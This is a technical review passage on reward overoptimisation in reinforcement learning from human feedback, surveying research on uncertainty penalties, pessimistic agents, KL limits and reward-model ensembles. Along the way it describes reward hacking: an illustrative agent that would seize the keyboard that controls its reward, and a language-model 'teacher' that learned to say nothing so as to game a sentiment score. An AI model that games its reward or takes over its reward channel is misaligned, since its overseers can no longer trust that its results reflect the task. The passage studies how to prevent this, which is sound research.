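In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) bound the error of the reward function as a whole. They describe a policy by a vector that lists how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is a vector of the same length, and a policy's total reward is the dot product of the two. After removing the parts of each reward that no change of policy can affect, they measure the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

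Training first moves the policy straight in the proxy reward's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, such as an action whose probability is already zero, and has to move along the boundary of the set of possible policies. If its new direction is more than 90° from the true reward, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

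Suppose the true reward is at an angle of at most θ to the proxy, and the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. The angle between the true reward and the direction of movement is then at most φ + θ, so the true reward must still be rising if φ + θ is below 90°. This is the same as cos φ > sin θ, where cos φ is the proxy's current rate of gain as a fraction of its highest possible rate. The stopping rule therefore ends training when that fraction falls below sin θ. For θ = 30°, this happens when the proxy's rate of gain falls below half its highest possible rate.

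Karwowski and colleagues also find the policy with the best worst case over all true rewards within an angle θ of the proxy. This policy maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty on the part of its vector perpendicular to the proxy. The penalty acts like an uncertainty penalty with weight tan θ, which is 0.58 at 30° and 5.7 at 80°.

The stopping rule was tested in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, across 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of them. The rule prevented every drop, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. In the other four-fifths of cases, where there was no drop to prevent, stopping early could only lose reward.

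Karwowski and colleagues constructed both rewards, so they knew the angle θ between them. Overestimating θ only makes the rule stop sooner than necessary, but underestimating it can make the result as bad as with no rule. They suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, which the summariser's laboratory could collect for a small sample. A harder obstacle is that the policy's vector would need an entry for every next word in every possible text. Karwowski and colleagues note that sampling can approximate the vector, but this may take a lot of computation and be noisy.

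### An agent that assumes the worst

The results so far need somebody to supply a bound on the error. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that derives its caution from its own beliefs. The agent has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives.
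2. At each step it takes the most probable models, in order, until they cover more than a fixed share s of its belief, such as 95%.
3. It values each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and selects the plan with the highest such value.
4. It then draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result beats its own plan by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act. It also does so if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

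In an Alignment Forum post with the same title, michaelcohen (2020), Cohen gives the example of an agent that considers two explanations of its rewards. The rewards might depend on how satisfied its operators are, or only on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. The numbers here are made up.

| Plan | Keys matter (belief 90%) | Satisfaction matters (belief 9%) | Average | Worst case |
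|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the keyboard | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Do the job well | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.8 |

An agent that maximises the average seizes the keyboard. The pessimistic agent does the job when s = 95%, because it considers both explanations, but seizes the keyboard when s = 85%, because it considers only the first. Its behaviour therefore depends on whether the set of explanations it considers includes the right one.

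The main theorem covers any event that has never happened before and that a program can recognise within set limits of time and memory. As s approaches 100%, the probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time approaches zero. The proof uses a "doomsday" model, which matches the true world until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, the two models' predictions are identical, so no evidence can lower the doomsday model's probability relative to the true one's. If s is high enough, the doomsday model stays in the set. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or lets the mentor act.

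The designers never have to define the event or even think of it. But the theorem applies equally to welcome events and disasters, so the agent would also avoid an unprecedented success. The required s can also be extremely high. The probability of failure is at most (1 − s)/w, where w is the initial probability of the doomsday model. If w is one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires s = 99.99999%. More complicated events generally have a smaller w and so require an even higher s.

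The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make this nearly certain by including every world that a computer could simulate, but then nobody can carry out the calculation. A smaller set of models makes the calculation easier but may leave out the true world, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. The mentor must also be trustworthy, since the theorem does not prevent the mentor from causing the event.

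Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of deferring approaches zero, but they do not bound how long this takes. In the post, michaelcohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, comments that it might always defer. The theorem rules that out in the long run, but the agent could still defer for too long to be useful.

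Later work looks for guarantees under more ordinary assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an agent that performs nearly as well as its mentor and gradually needs less help, even when some errors are irreparable. To avoid asking too often, the agent has to accurately recognise situations unlike any it has experienced.

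### Rare outputs with enormous errors

A KL penalty alone gives no such protection if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, while its true reward stays about the same as the reference policy's.

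Suppose, for example, that a fraction 1/t³ of the reference policy's outputs have an error above t. A new policy copies the reference policy but raises the share of these outputs to 10/t. Its average proxy reward then rises by about 15, regardless of t.

| Error threshold t | Share of outputs above it | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
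| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

The KL divergence approaches zero because it averages over outputs, almost all of which are unchanged. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 112.

The table's last column shows a different measure of distance, which gives more weight to large increases in probability and so rises as the bad outputs become rarer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence rules out unbounded inflation for a broad class of tails, though not for tails as heavy as those in this example. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the closely related χ² divergence to make best-of-N pessimistic. Ordinary best-of-N can achieve the smallest possible loss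 only if N is well tuned and the reference policy meets a strict coverage condition. The pessimistic version achieves this loss without the coverage condition.

An uncertainty penalty λu, subtracted from the estimated reward, protects against large overestimates only if u grows with the error. If λu exceeds every overestimate, the penalised score never exceeds the true reward, so even an enormous error brings no gain. If u is capped at 100 and λ = 1, an output whose reward is overestimated by 1,000,000 keeps at least 999,900 of that advantage.

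Light-tailed errors can also be a problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. They think independence fails in practice, and give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward. True reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for outputs with a true reward below −1 or above 1, but its error has a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre outputs in between.

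In this example, about 97% of the outputs with a proxy reward above 3 are mediocre. If u is the error's standard deviation and λ = 3, the penalty subtracts 6 from the score of every mediocre output. Then only about 0.3% of the outputs with a penalised score above 3 are mediocre. But if selection keeps only the top one in a hundred million outputs, about half of those kept are mediocre, and with stricter selection most are. A penalty based on the typical size of the error therefore protects against a limited amount of optimisation, and a larger λ raises the limit.

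Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best text they found in 1% of its outputs would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. They did not search every possible text, and they expect that future reward models may have heavy-tailed errors. Their results suggest that the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues measured came from errors that depend on the true reward, though Kwa and colleagues don't rule out heavy tails in Gao's reward models.

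### Staying close to an imitator

A KL penalty also assumes that the reference policy is safe to stay close to. The reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the people. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator is unsure and gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that matches the imitator exactly, including on this action, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the people.

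Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator in a situation unlike any in its data. The imitator assigns some probability to people switching to a new behaviour there, and it gives simple behaviours, such as maximising a simply defined reward, more probability than complicated ones. A policy that makes the switch adds to its KL divergence from the imitator only once, because the imitator then assigns high probability to the behaviour continuing. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of one in a million, the total divergence is at most 13.8, however long the policy runs. More training data hardly help, because simple situations that have never occurred before keep arising.

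Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in the language model Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher in a chat, rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone, and capped its KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation. With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then sent empty replies too, and the scoring model gave each a neutral 0.5. With a cap of 10, the teacher did this less consistently. A language-model judge preferred the original teacher's conversations 89% of the time against the policy capped at 20 and 85% against the policy capped at 10.

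A cap of 10 allows behaviour that the original model would show in roughly one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. In longer conversations with the same cap, the silences were at least as frequent, because most of the penalty came at the start. The experiment supports the part of the argument about simple behaviours, but it does not show that the most rewarding behaviours are generally simple. The researchers say current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

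The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It considers several plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if one model gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and another gives 50%, 50% and 0%, the imitator assigns 50%, 29% and 0%, and asks for help the remaining 21% of the time. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people.

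Requests for help become rarer over time, but their total number may grow without limit. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. An ensemble could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

An uncertainty penalty could help because a low probability from an imitator can mean either that people rarely do something or that the imitator is uncertain what they would do. A good u would be high in the second case, and the policy would be penalised for every uncertain output instead of once. But a penalty on uncertainty about the reward might not have stopped the silent teacher. Several sentiment models would probably all rate an empty reply as neutral, so their disagreement, and therefore the penalty, would be small. The fault lay in using the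 student's tone to measure good teaching, an error all of those models share.

### Where the estimate has to be right

All these guarantees fail if the measure of uncertainty is too small where the proxy is badly wrong. In the three-step proof for the penalised score, if the proxy overrates the chosen summary by ε more than u allows, the bound on the loss rises from 2u(y*) to 2u(y*) + ε. Suppose a fourth summary, D, has a proxy reward of 12, an uncertainty of 0.5 and a true reward of 4. Its penalised score of 11.5 beats B's 7.0, so D is chosen, and ε is 7.5.

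A small error in u therefore does little harm, but the error has to be small for the output that the optimiser chooses, and the average error over ordinary outputs may be a poor guide to that. If u is large enough for 99.9% of the reference policy's outputs, best-of-N with N = 10,000 still draws about ten of the exceptions for each paper, and it tends to keep the one that the proxy overrates most. So a test of u has to include outputs selected by optimisation, and someone who has read the paper has to determine their true quality.

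## How is uncertainty measured, and has penalising it worked in language models?

The guarantees in the last section require u to be large wherever the proxy reward is badly wrong. Nobody can compute that error directly, so researchers base u on something that tends to accompany it, such as disagreement between reward models or distance from familiar outputs. They have tested these substitutes in selection, where best-of-N uses the penalised score and the language model stays fixed, and in training, where the penalised score is used to update the model. Training is the harder test because the model can drift towards outputs where u is too small.

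### Disagreement between reward models

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same human comparisons, but they end up different because training is partly random, for example in the order of the comparisons. They should agree where the comparisons settle a question and differ where they don't, and u is usually the variance of their scores.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to a short answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues attribute such differences to small comparison datasets and short, partly random training. Some of the spread may be harmless, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so one model may score everything two points higher than another. Researchers therefore need to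 put the scores on a common scale before measuring disagreement.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design to compare an ensemble's mean, its minimum, and its mean minus a multiple of the variance. For selection, they drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Even with that many answers, they saw no overoptimisation when they used the minimum or the variance penalty. Averaging alone was not enough, because using the mean did lead to overoptimisation when they corrupted a quarter of the training labels.

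The results were weaker in training. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the minimum and the variance penalty both reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Both matched or beat a single reward model at every KL weight Coste and colleagues tried, and the findings held across model and dataset sizes.

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute and storage as a single model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving one network three final scoring layers. It uses three because Coste and colleagues had found no gain from a fourth or fifth ensemble member. In PPO training with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model, and the three-layer version largely corrected this.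 However, the three layers can disagree only about how to weigh the features that the shared network computes, so if those features conflate confident wording with accuracy, all three layers inherit the mistake.

Other estimators also need only one model. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, describes reward models that predict a variance along with each score, and Bayesian reward models, which replace a single set of network weights with a probability distribution over possible weights. That distribution represents epistemic uncertainty, but a predicted variance may reflect disagreement between the people who judged the outputs, which the penalty should mostly ignore. The ranges behind Pan and colleagues' reliability weights come from conformal prediction, which adjusts them on held-out examples until they contain the intended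 share of scores.

### Using the variance to hold the policy back

Banerjee and colleagues do not subtract the variance from the reward. They use it to set the strength of the KL penalty separately for each output, so that training maximises the average of

r̂(x, y) − σ²(x, y) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where σ² is the ensemble's variance. Making an output ten times more likely costs 9.2 points if its variance is 4, but only 0.6 points if its variance is 0.25. The policy can therefore move freely where the ensemble agrees.

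The paper also gives a formula for the best policy under this kind of objective. It multiplies each output's probability by exp(r̂/(βσ²)), which favours outputs with a high ratio of reward to variance. The formula can't be right in general, because adding ten points to every score changes all those ratios but leaves the objective's ranking of policies unchanged. The experiments optimise the objective directly and don't depend on the formula.

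In the main experiment, Banerjee and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 against their ten reward models, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They repeated the training 80 times with the variance and 80 times without it:

| | Ordinary training | Variance-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of true reward across runs | 0.076 | 0.012 |
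| Runs that ended below the reference policy | 29% | 5% |

The difference between the averages is small enough to be due to chance. But far fewer runs went badly with the method, which matters to a laboratory that will train once and cannot check the result.

Six further comparisons used larger language models as judges. Each judge gave a range for an output's score, and the researchers used a random number from that range for training and the midpoint as the true reward. The risk of ending below the reference policy fell in all six, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in the worst. But using the midpoint this way assumes that the judge is right on average about every output. The tests therefore measure how well the method handles added noise, but don't include the consistent errors that a policy can exploit.

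The strength of the KL penalty is also a possible confound in this comparison. In the algorithm as written, ordinary training has a KL weight of 1, while variance-aware training has a KL weight equal to the variance, which is 33 when a judge's range is 20 points. The variance-aware policies may have been steadier partly because this much stronger penalty held them near the reference policy. A control group with the same average KL weight for every output would test this explanation. One result suggests that differences between outputs matter. Narrowing the scoring scale from 1–100 to 1–10 made the judges' ranges more alike and shrank the advantage in variance from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8. But the narrower scale also lowered the variances, and therefore the KL weight.

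### Distance from familiar outputs

A single reward model can also show when an output is unlike those it was trained on. Its inner layers turn a text into a list of numbers, called features, and unusual outputs may have unusual features. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalise outputs whose features lie far from those of the reference policy's outputs.

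They start with a special reward model called InfoRM. It compresses each output to 128 or 256 features, and its training keeps information that helps predict people's preferences while charging for everything else it retains about the text. The researchers then run the reference policy's outputs through it and record the features' average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. For a new output with features s, the uncertainty estimate is the Mahalanobis distance

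u = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

This measures distance relative to normal variation. Suppose one feature usually varies by 10 and another, unrelated feature by 1. An output 10 above average on the first feature has a distance of 1, and an output 10 above average on the second has a distance of 10.

Miao and colleagues tested whether distance indicates bad outputs by asking GPT-4 to flag outputs that repeated themselves, refused harmless requests or went off topic. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the flagged outputs were much further from the average than the trained policy's other outputs. Straight-line distance, which ignores normal variation, did not separate the two groups well. In an ordinary reward model, unusual features did not reliably indicate a flagged output. The estimator therefore depends on InfoRM's compression, so a laboratory could not simply add it to an existing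 reward model.

For a linear reward model, penalising this distance is the same as assuming the worst. Let the reward be θᵀh, where h is an output's list of features and θ gives each feature's weight. Miao and colleagues' proof has three parts:

1. The human comparisons give a best guess θ̂ and rule out weights far from it. The weights that remain form an ellipsoid around θ̂, which is narrow in directions where the compared outputs varied a lot and wide where they varied little.
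2. The lowest reward that any of these weights gives an output is θ̂ᵀh − √B · √(hᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ h), where B sets the size of the ellipsoid and Σ_c describes how the features differed within the compared pairs.
3. If both outputs in every pair are independent draws from the reference policy, and the features average zero, then Σ_c is twice the reference policy's own covariance matrix. The second square root is then proportional to the Mahalanobis distance.

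Suppose there is one feature, with an estimated weight of θ̂ = 2, and the comparisons allow any weight from 1.5 to 2.5. An output with h = 1 has an estimated reward of 2 and a worst case of 1.5, so the penalty is 0.5. An output with h = 10 has an estimated reward of 20 and a worst case of 15, so the penalty is 5. The second penalty is larger because an error in the weight changes the reward more for an output far from the average. Jin and colleagues' penalty for linear problems has the same form.

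The real system departs from the proof in several ways. InfoRM turns features into a reward with a non-linear network. Its comparisons came from datasets published by Anthropic, while the reference policies were trained on a separate collection of chatbot conversations, so the compared outputs were not sampled from the reference policy. In the proof, Σ_c is a sum over all comparisons, so four times as many comparisons would halve the penalty. The distance used in training depends only on the reference policy's outputs, so adding human judgements does not change it. It measures how much an output differs from what the reference policy usually produces, which is only an indirect guide to how uncertain the reward model's score is.

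The experiments used PPO training, and GPT-4 chose between the outputs of two policies. The table has the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent of InfoRM with the distance penalty | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM without a penalty | won 28%, lost 24% | won 39%, lost 16% |
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | won 57%, lost 13% | won 30%, lost 24% |
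| Ensemble with a variance penalty | won 50%, lost 16% | won 57%, lost 11% |

The distance penalty accounts for little of the large margin over the ensemble. InfoRM without the penalty already beat the ensemble 49% to 16% on helpfulness and 54% to 13% on harmlessness. The penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still overoptimised late in training. On helpfulness prompts, its main advantage was that it did not restrict the policy as a KL penalty did. The method also did better than the alternatives at summarising Reddit posts, again as judged by GPT-4.

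Calculating the distance takes little computation, because the average and the covariance matrix are computed only once and each new output then requires a calculation with a matrix of at most 256 rows and columns. Miao and colleagues also used the distance to decide when to stop training. They tracked the share of outputs too far from the average to be ordinary variation, and stopped early when that share rose. With this rule, an ordinary reward model produced better policies than it did with a KL penalty.

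### Errors of a second network

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) borrow their uncertainty estimator from research on exploration. An exploring agent can train a network to predict a fixed function of what it observes, then seek out situations where the prediction fails, because these are probably new. Yu and colleagues instead penalise outputs for which the prediction fails.

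Their method uses two networks. The target consists of the reward model's early layers, which they freeze, so that it always turns the same output into the same features. The predictor is a smaller network that learns to reproduce those features. It practises on ordinary outputs of the language model and should therefore do well on similar ones and badly on strange ones. The uncertainty estimate is its squared error:

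u(x, y) = ‖predictor(x, y) − target(x, y)‖².

Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled outputs but no human judgements. Scoring an output takes one extra pass through each network, which uses about as much compute as running the reward model.

A more accurate predictor can make selection worse. Full-size predictors had about half the error of smaller ones on ordinary outputs, but selection with them was 78% to 80% accurate, compared with 81% to 82% for the smaller ones. A strong predictor also learns to reproduce the features of outputs unlike those it was trained on, so u stays low when it should rise. The choice of target also affected accuracy, which never exceeded 75% at the largest N when a network with random weights replaced the reward model's layers.

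The experiments used the penalised score only to select one of up to 512 answers that Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, wrote to each question. The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks outside mathematics. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answer at N = 512, with the best accuracy at any N in brackets.

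| | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Uncertainty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline at large N and beat the best result that the reward model achieved at any N. According to Yu and colleagues, the pessimistic form of best-of-N in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* also avoids the decline but struggles to beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

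The last column, "Uncertainty alone", shows the results of choosing the answer with the lowest u and ignoring the reward model. On BIG-Bench Hard this was right 22.1% of the time, and taking the reward model's score into account halved that to 11.0%. The reward model's accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as N grew, so a very high score was evidence that an answer was wrong. Subtracting a penalty from such a score can only reduce the harm, and the best penalty weight here would be so large that the reward model no longer affected the choice.

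The result also suggests that u measures something other than the size of the reward model's error, which would show how far to trust a score but not which answer is correct. This u mainly measures how typical an answer is, and typical answers to these questions were correct more often than those the reward model scored highest. Even on GSM8K, the reward model added only 0.8 points to what u achieved alone. In a separate test of weightings, the best mixture at N = 512 gave u 80% of the weight and the score 20%, which corresponds to λ = 4 when both are on the same scale.

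Two of the paper's examples show what counts as typical. The prompt asked for the final number after four hash marks. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marks first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the marks from 976th to first. If the program that checks the answers needs the marks to find the final number, choosing well-formatted answers raises accuracy even when the reasoning is no better. Yu and colleagues say the penalty favours correct format and familiarity.

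The summariser's most typical output is likely to be bland. In the earlier example, choosing among the three summaries by u alone always picks A, the paraphrase of the abstract.

### Adding disagreement between people

The estimators so far use models to measure uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* also measures how much human annotators' judgements vary. However, its experiments use simulated robots and agents that move around a grid rather than language models, and a program generates the judgements in place of real annotators.

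The method divides by uncertainty instead of subtracting it. If μ is the average of several estimates of an action's long-term value, σ_m their spread and σ_h the spread between annotators, then the agent chooses the action with the highest

μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)).

α and β set the relative importance of the two kinds of spread. In the experiments, λ was 2 and α and β were both 0.5, so the denominator was 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action worth 9 scores 9 with no uncertainty and 3 if the two spreads add up to 2. Division never turns a positive value negative, but it raises negative values, as Houliston and colleagues' factor does.

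In the smallest grid, the agent loses 0.1 points per step and earns 10 for reaching a goal. A trap square gives 4 points that do not count towards the true reward. With ordinary training, the agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode. Discounting with the spread between value estimates alone reduced this to 4, with annotator disagreement alone to 9, and with both to about zero. When the agent calculated both kinds of uncertainty but did not use them to discount, it still visited the trap about 13 times.

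The spread between models might not be enough. An agent that repeatedly visits the trap collects plenty of evidence that it pays 4 points, so all its value estimates converge on the same wrong answer. Disagreement between people does not fade with repeated visits, and in the experiment σ_h stayed high at the trap for all 500 episodes.

But the simulation was built to give that result. One of the three artificial annotators had a noise level of 1.0 at the trap and 0.2 everywhere else, so σ_h effectively marked the trap's location. Real annotators might all like a misleading output, in which case σ_h would be low where the agent needed a warning.

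It is also unclear whether the agent completed the task. Its true return settled near −4.0, the return for an agent that uses all 40 allowed steps without reaching the goal. Its observed return of 9.1 would fit an agent that reached the goal in about ten steps. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but the numbers in its own table differ by 13.1. That is still 83% below the baseline's gap of 77.6, though the paper reports a 96% reduction. Training took two to three times as much computation as with a single value estimate. All this makes the study weak evidence about language models, although its argument for combining sources of uncertainty may still be sound.

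### Do the results carry over to tasks without answers?

In all these experiments the researchers had something to use as the truth, which they hid from the learner.

| Study | Selection or training | What stood in for true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Both | A larger reward model |
| *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* | Training | A larger reward model |
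| Banerjee and colleagues | Training | A larger reward model, or the midpoint of a judge's range |
| Miao and colleagues | Training | GPT-4's preferences |
| Yu and colleagues | Selection | Known correct answers |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* | Training, without a language model | A reward built into the simulation |

Hiding the truth from the learner is a fair way to test the penalty, but researchers can still use the truth to choose settings, as Ono and colleagues did. Miao and colleagues, for instance, compared penalty weights using GPT-4's preferences and found that 0.1 worked best.

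Selection results carry over least well to training a policy. Choosing the best of N outputs gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.2 for N = 512 and 8.4 for N = 12,500. In Ono and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training reached its highest true reward at a divergence of about 100. The two kinds of optimisation are not strictly comparable at the same divergence, but training evidently moves the policy much further from the reference. This may partly explain why Coste and colleagues' ensembles needed a KL penalty in training but not in selection. No result yet shows whether Yu and colleagues' estimator would remain reliable if a policy learned to write outputs with a low u.

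Mathematics problems also suit an estimator that favours familiar answers. Correct answers end in the same number and often follow similar steps, while mistakes can take many forms, so a typical answer has a good chance of being right. But a research summary has no single correct version. If most of the model's summaries omit a study's main limitation, a typical summary will omit it too, and the penalty will fall on the few that include it.

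Tests that treat a larger reward model's scores as the truth come closer to open-ended writing, but they leave out the faults of human judgement. Most of the proxy models' errors in these tests come from too little data or capacity, and an ensemble is well suited to detecting such errors. It would not detect a preference for confident summaries over accurate ones if all its members had learned that preference from the same readers.

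Miao and colleagues' experiment on Reddit summaries is the most relevant to the laboratory because it combines training with open-ended writing and an outside judge. GPT-4's verdicts are informative here because it can read a short post and compare it with the summary. It is less clear that a judge could do this for a long technical paper, where a summary may be fluent, concise and on topic but still misstate the result. The flagged outputs in the wider study had obvious faults, such as repetition and needless refusals, so the link between distance and bad quality may not extend to mistakes that are hard to see.

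The laboratory could test this by training one policy with the penalty and one without, having both summarise the same papers, and paying people to read each paper and choose the better summary without knowing which policy wrote it. If readers truly prefer the penalised policy's summaries 60% of the time, about 200 papers would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those 200 judgements are a small fraction of the few thousand the laboratory has already bought to train the reward model, although each would take longer if the reader has to check the summary against the whole paper.

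## How should the penalty be calibrated?

Calibrating the penalty λu involves two separate tasks. The uncertainty estimate u has to be larger where the reward model's error is larger, and the weight λ has to convert u into the right number of points. Doubling every u and halving λ leaves every penalty unchanged, so a larger λ can correct a u that is uniformly too small. But no choice of λ will help if u is lower for a badly overrated summary than for a well-judged one.

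### Testing whether u tracks the error

The test requires an audit set, a small sample of outputs whose true quality somebody has established. For the summariser, an expert reads the paper and then grades the summary. Each audited output has a proxy reward r̂, an uncertainty u and a true reward r, so the laboratory can compare u with the error r̂ − r.

The grade has to be on the reward model's scale. This is easy if the reward model predicts grades, but if it was trained on comparisons, each audit needs several readers. For example, if eight out of ten readers prefer a summary to a standard one, its true reward is about log(8/2) = 1.4 points higher than the standard summary's.

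One simple check is to sort the audited outputs by u and see whether errors are smaller in the half with the lowest u. Pan and colleagues evaluated reward models on their most confident half. On HelpSteer, a collection of graded answers, a model without an uncertainty estimate had a mean squared error of 0.61 on randomly chosen answers. An ensemble had an error of 0.43 on its most confident half, and their own model had 0.39 on its most confident half. Some of this gain may come from better predictions overall, so a laboratory should compare the two halves for the same model. The test answers came from the same source as the training answers, whereas a penalty has to work on outputs that optimisation has favoured.

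Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested uncertainty measures under both conditions. They trained an ensemble of networks to predict the result of each movement of a simulated robot. In the easier test, they measured the ensemble's errors on data that other policies had collected. In the harder test, they trained policies inside the learned simulation without a penalty and picked the five whose success the simulation overestimated most. They then replayed those policies' actions in the real simulator to find the errors. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the error, which is 1 if u puts the errors in exactly the right order and 0 if u and the errors are unrelated.

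| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah robot, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper robot, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble's standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest variance any member predicts | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
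| KL divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The standard deviation did best or tied for best in every column. Two more elaborate measures, both from published methods, were almost useless on HalfCheetah. Every measure also did worse there on the exploiting policies than on other data, so an audit of ordinary outputs would have overstated the penalty's reliability. This drop did not occur on Hopper.

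Lu and colleagues also compared how well a high u might indicate large errors and distance from the training data. The standard deviation was higher for a step from the 10% with the largest errors than for a step from the rest about 90% of the time. For the 10% of steps furthest from the training data, the figure was 79%. The ensemble could therefore have a low standard deviation and still be accurate in unfamiliar situations. A penalty based only on distance from familiar outputs would discourage those accurate predictions too.

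A good ranking does not guarantee a good penalty. The ensemble's variance is the square of its standard deviation, and the two had nearly the same rank correlations. Yet using the variance as a penalty never led to high performance on Hopper, while it brought significant gains on HalfCheetah. If one output has three times the standard deviation of another, squaring makes its penalty nine times as large, so it penalizes the most doubtful outputs more heavily relative to the rest.

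### Noise in small ensembles

An ensemble of five reward models gives only a rough estimate of the variance of their scores. If the scores of K models are normally distributed, the estimated variance has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)). Hahami and colleagues point out that this is about 71% for K = 5. The error is 100% for three models and 47% for ten, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 models.

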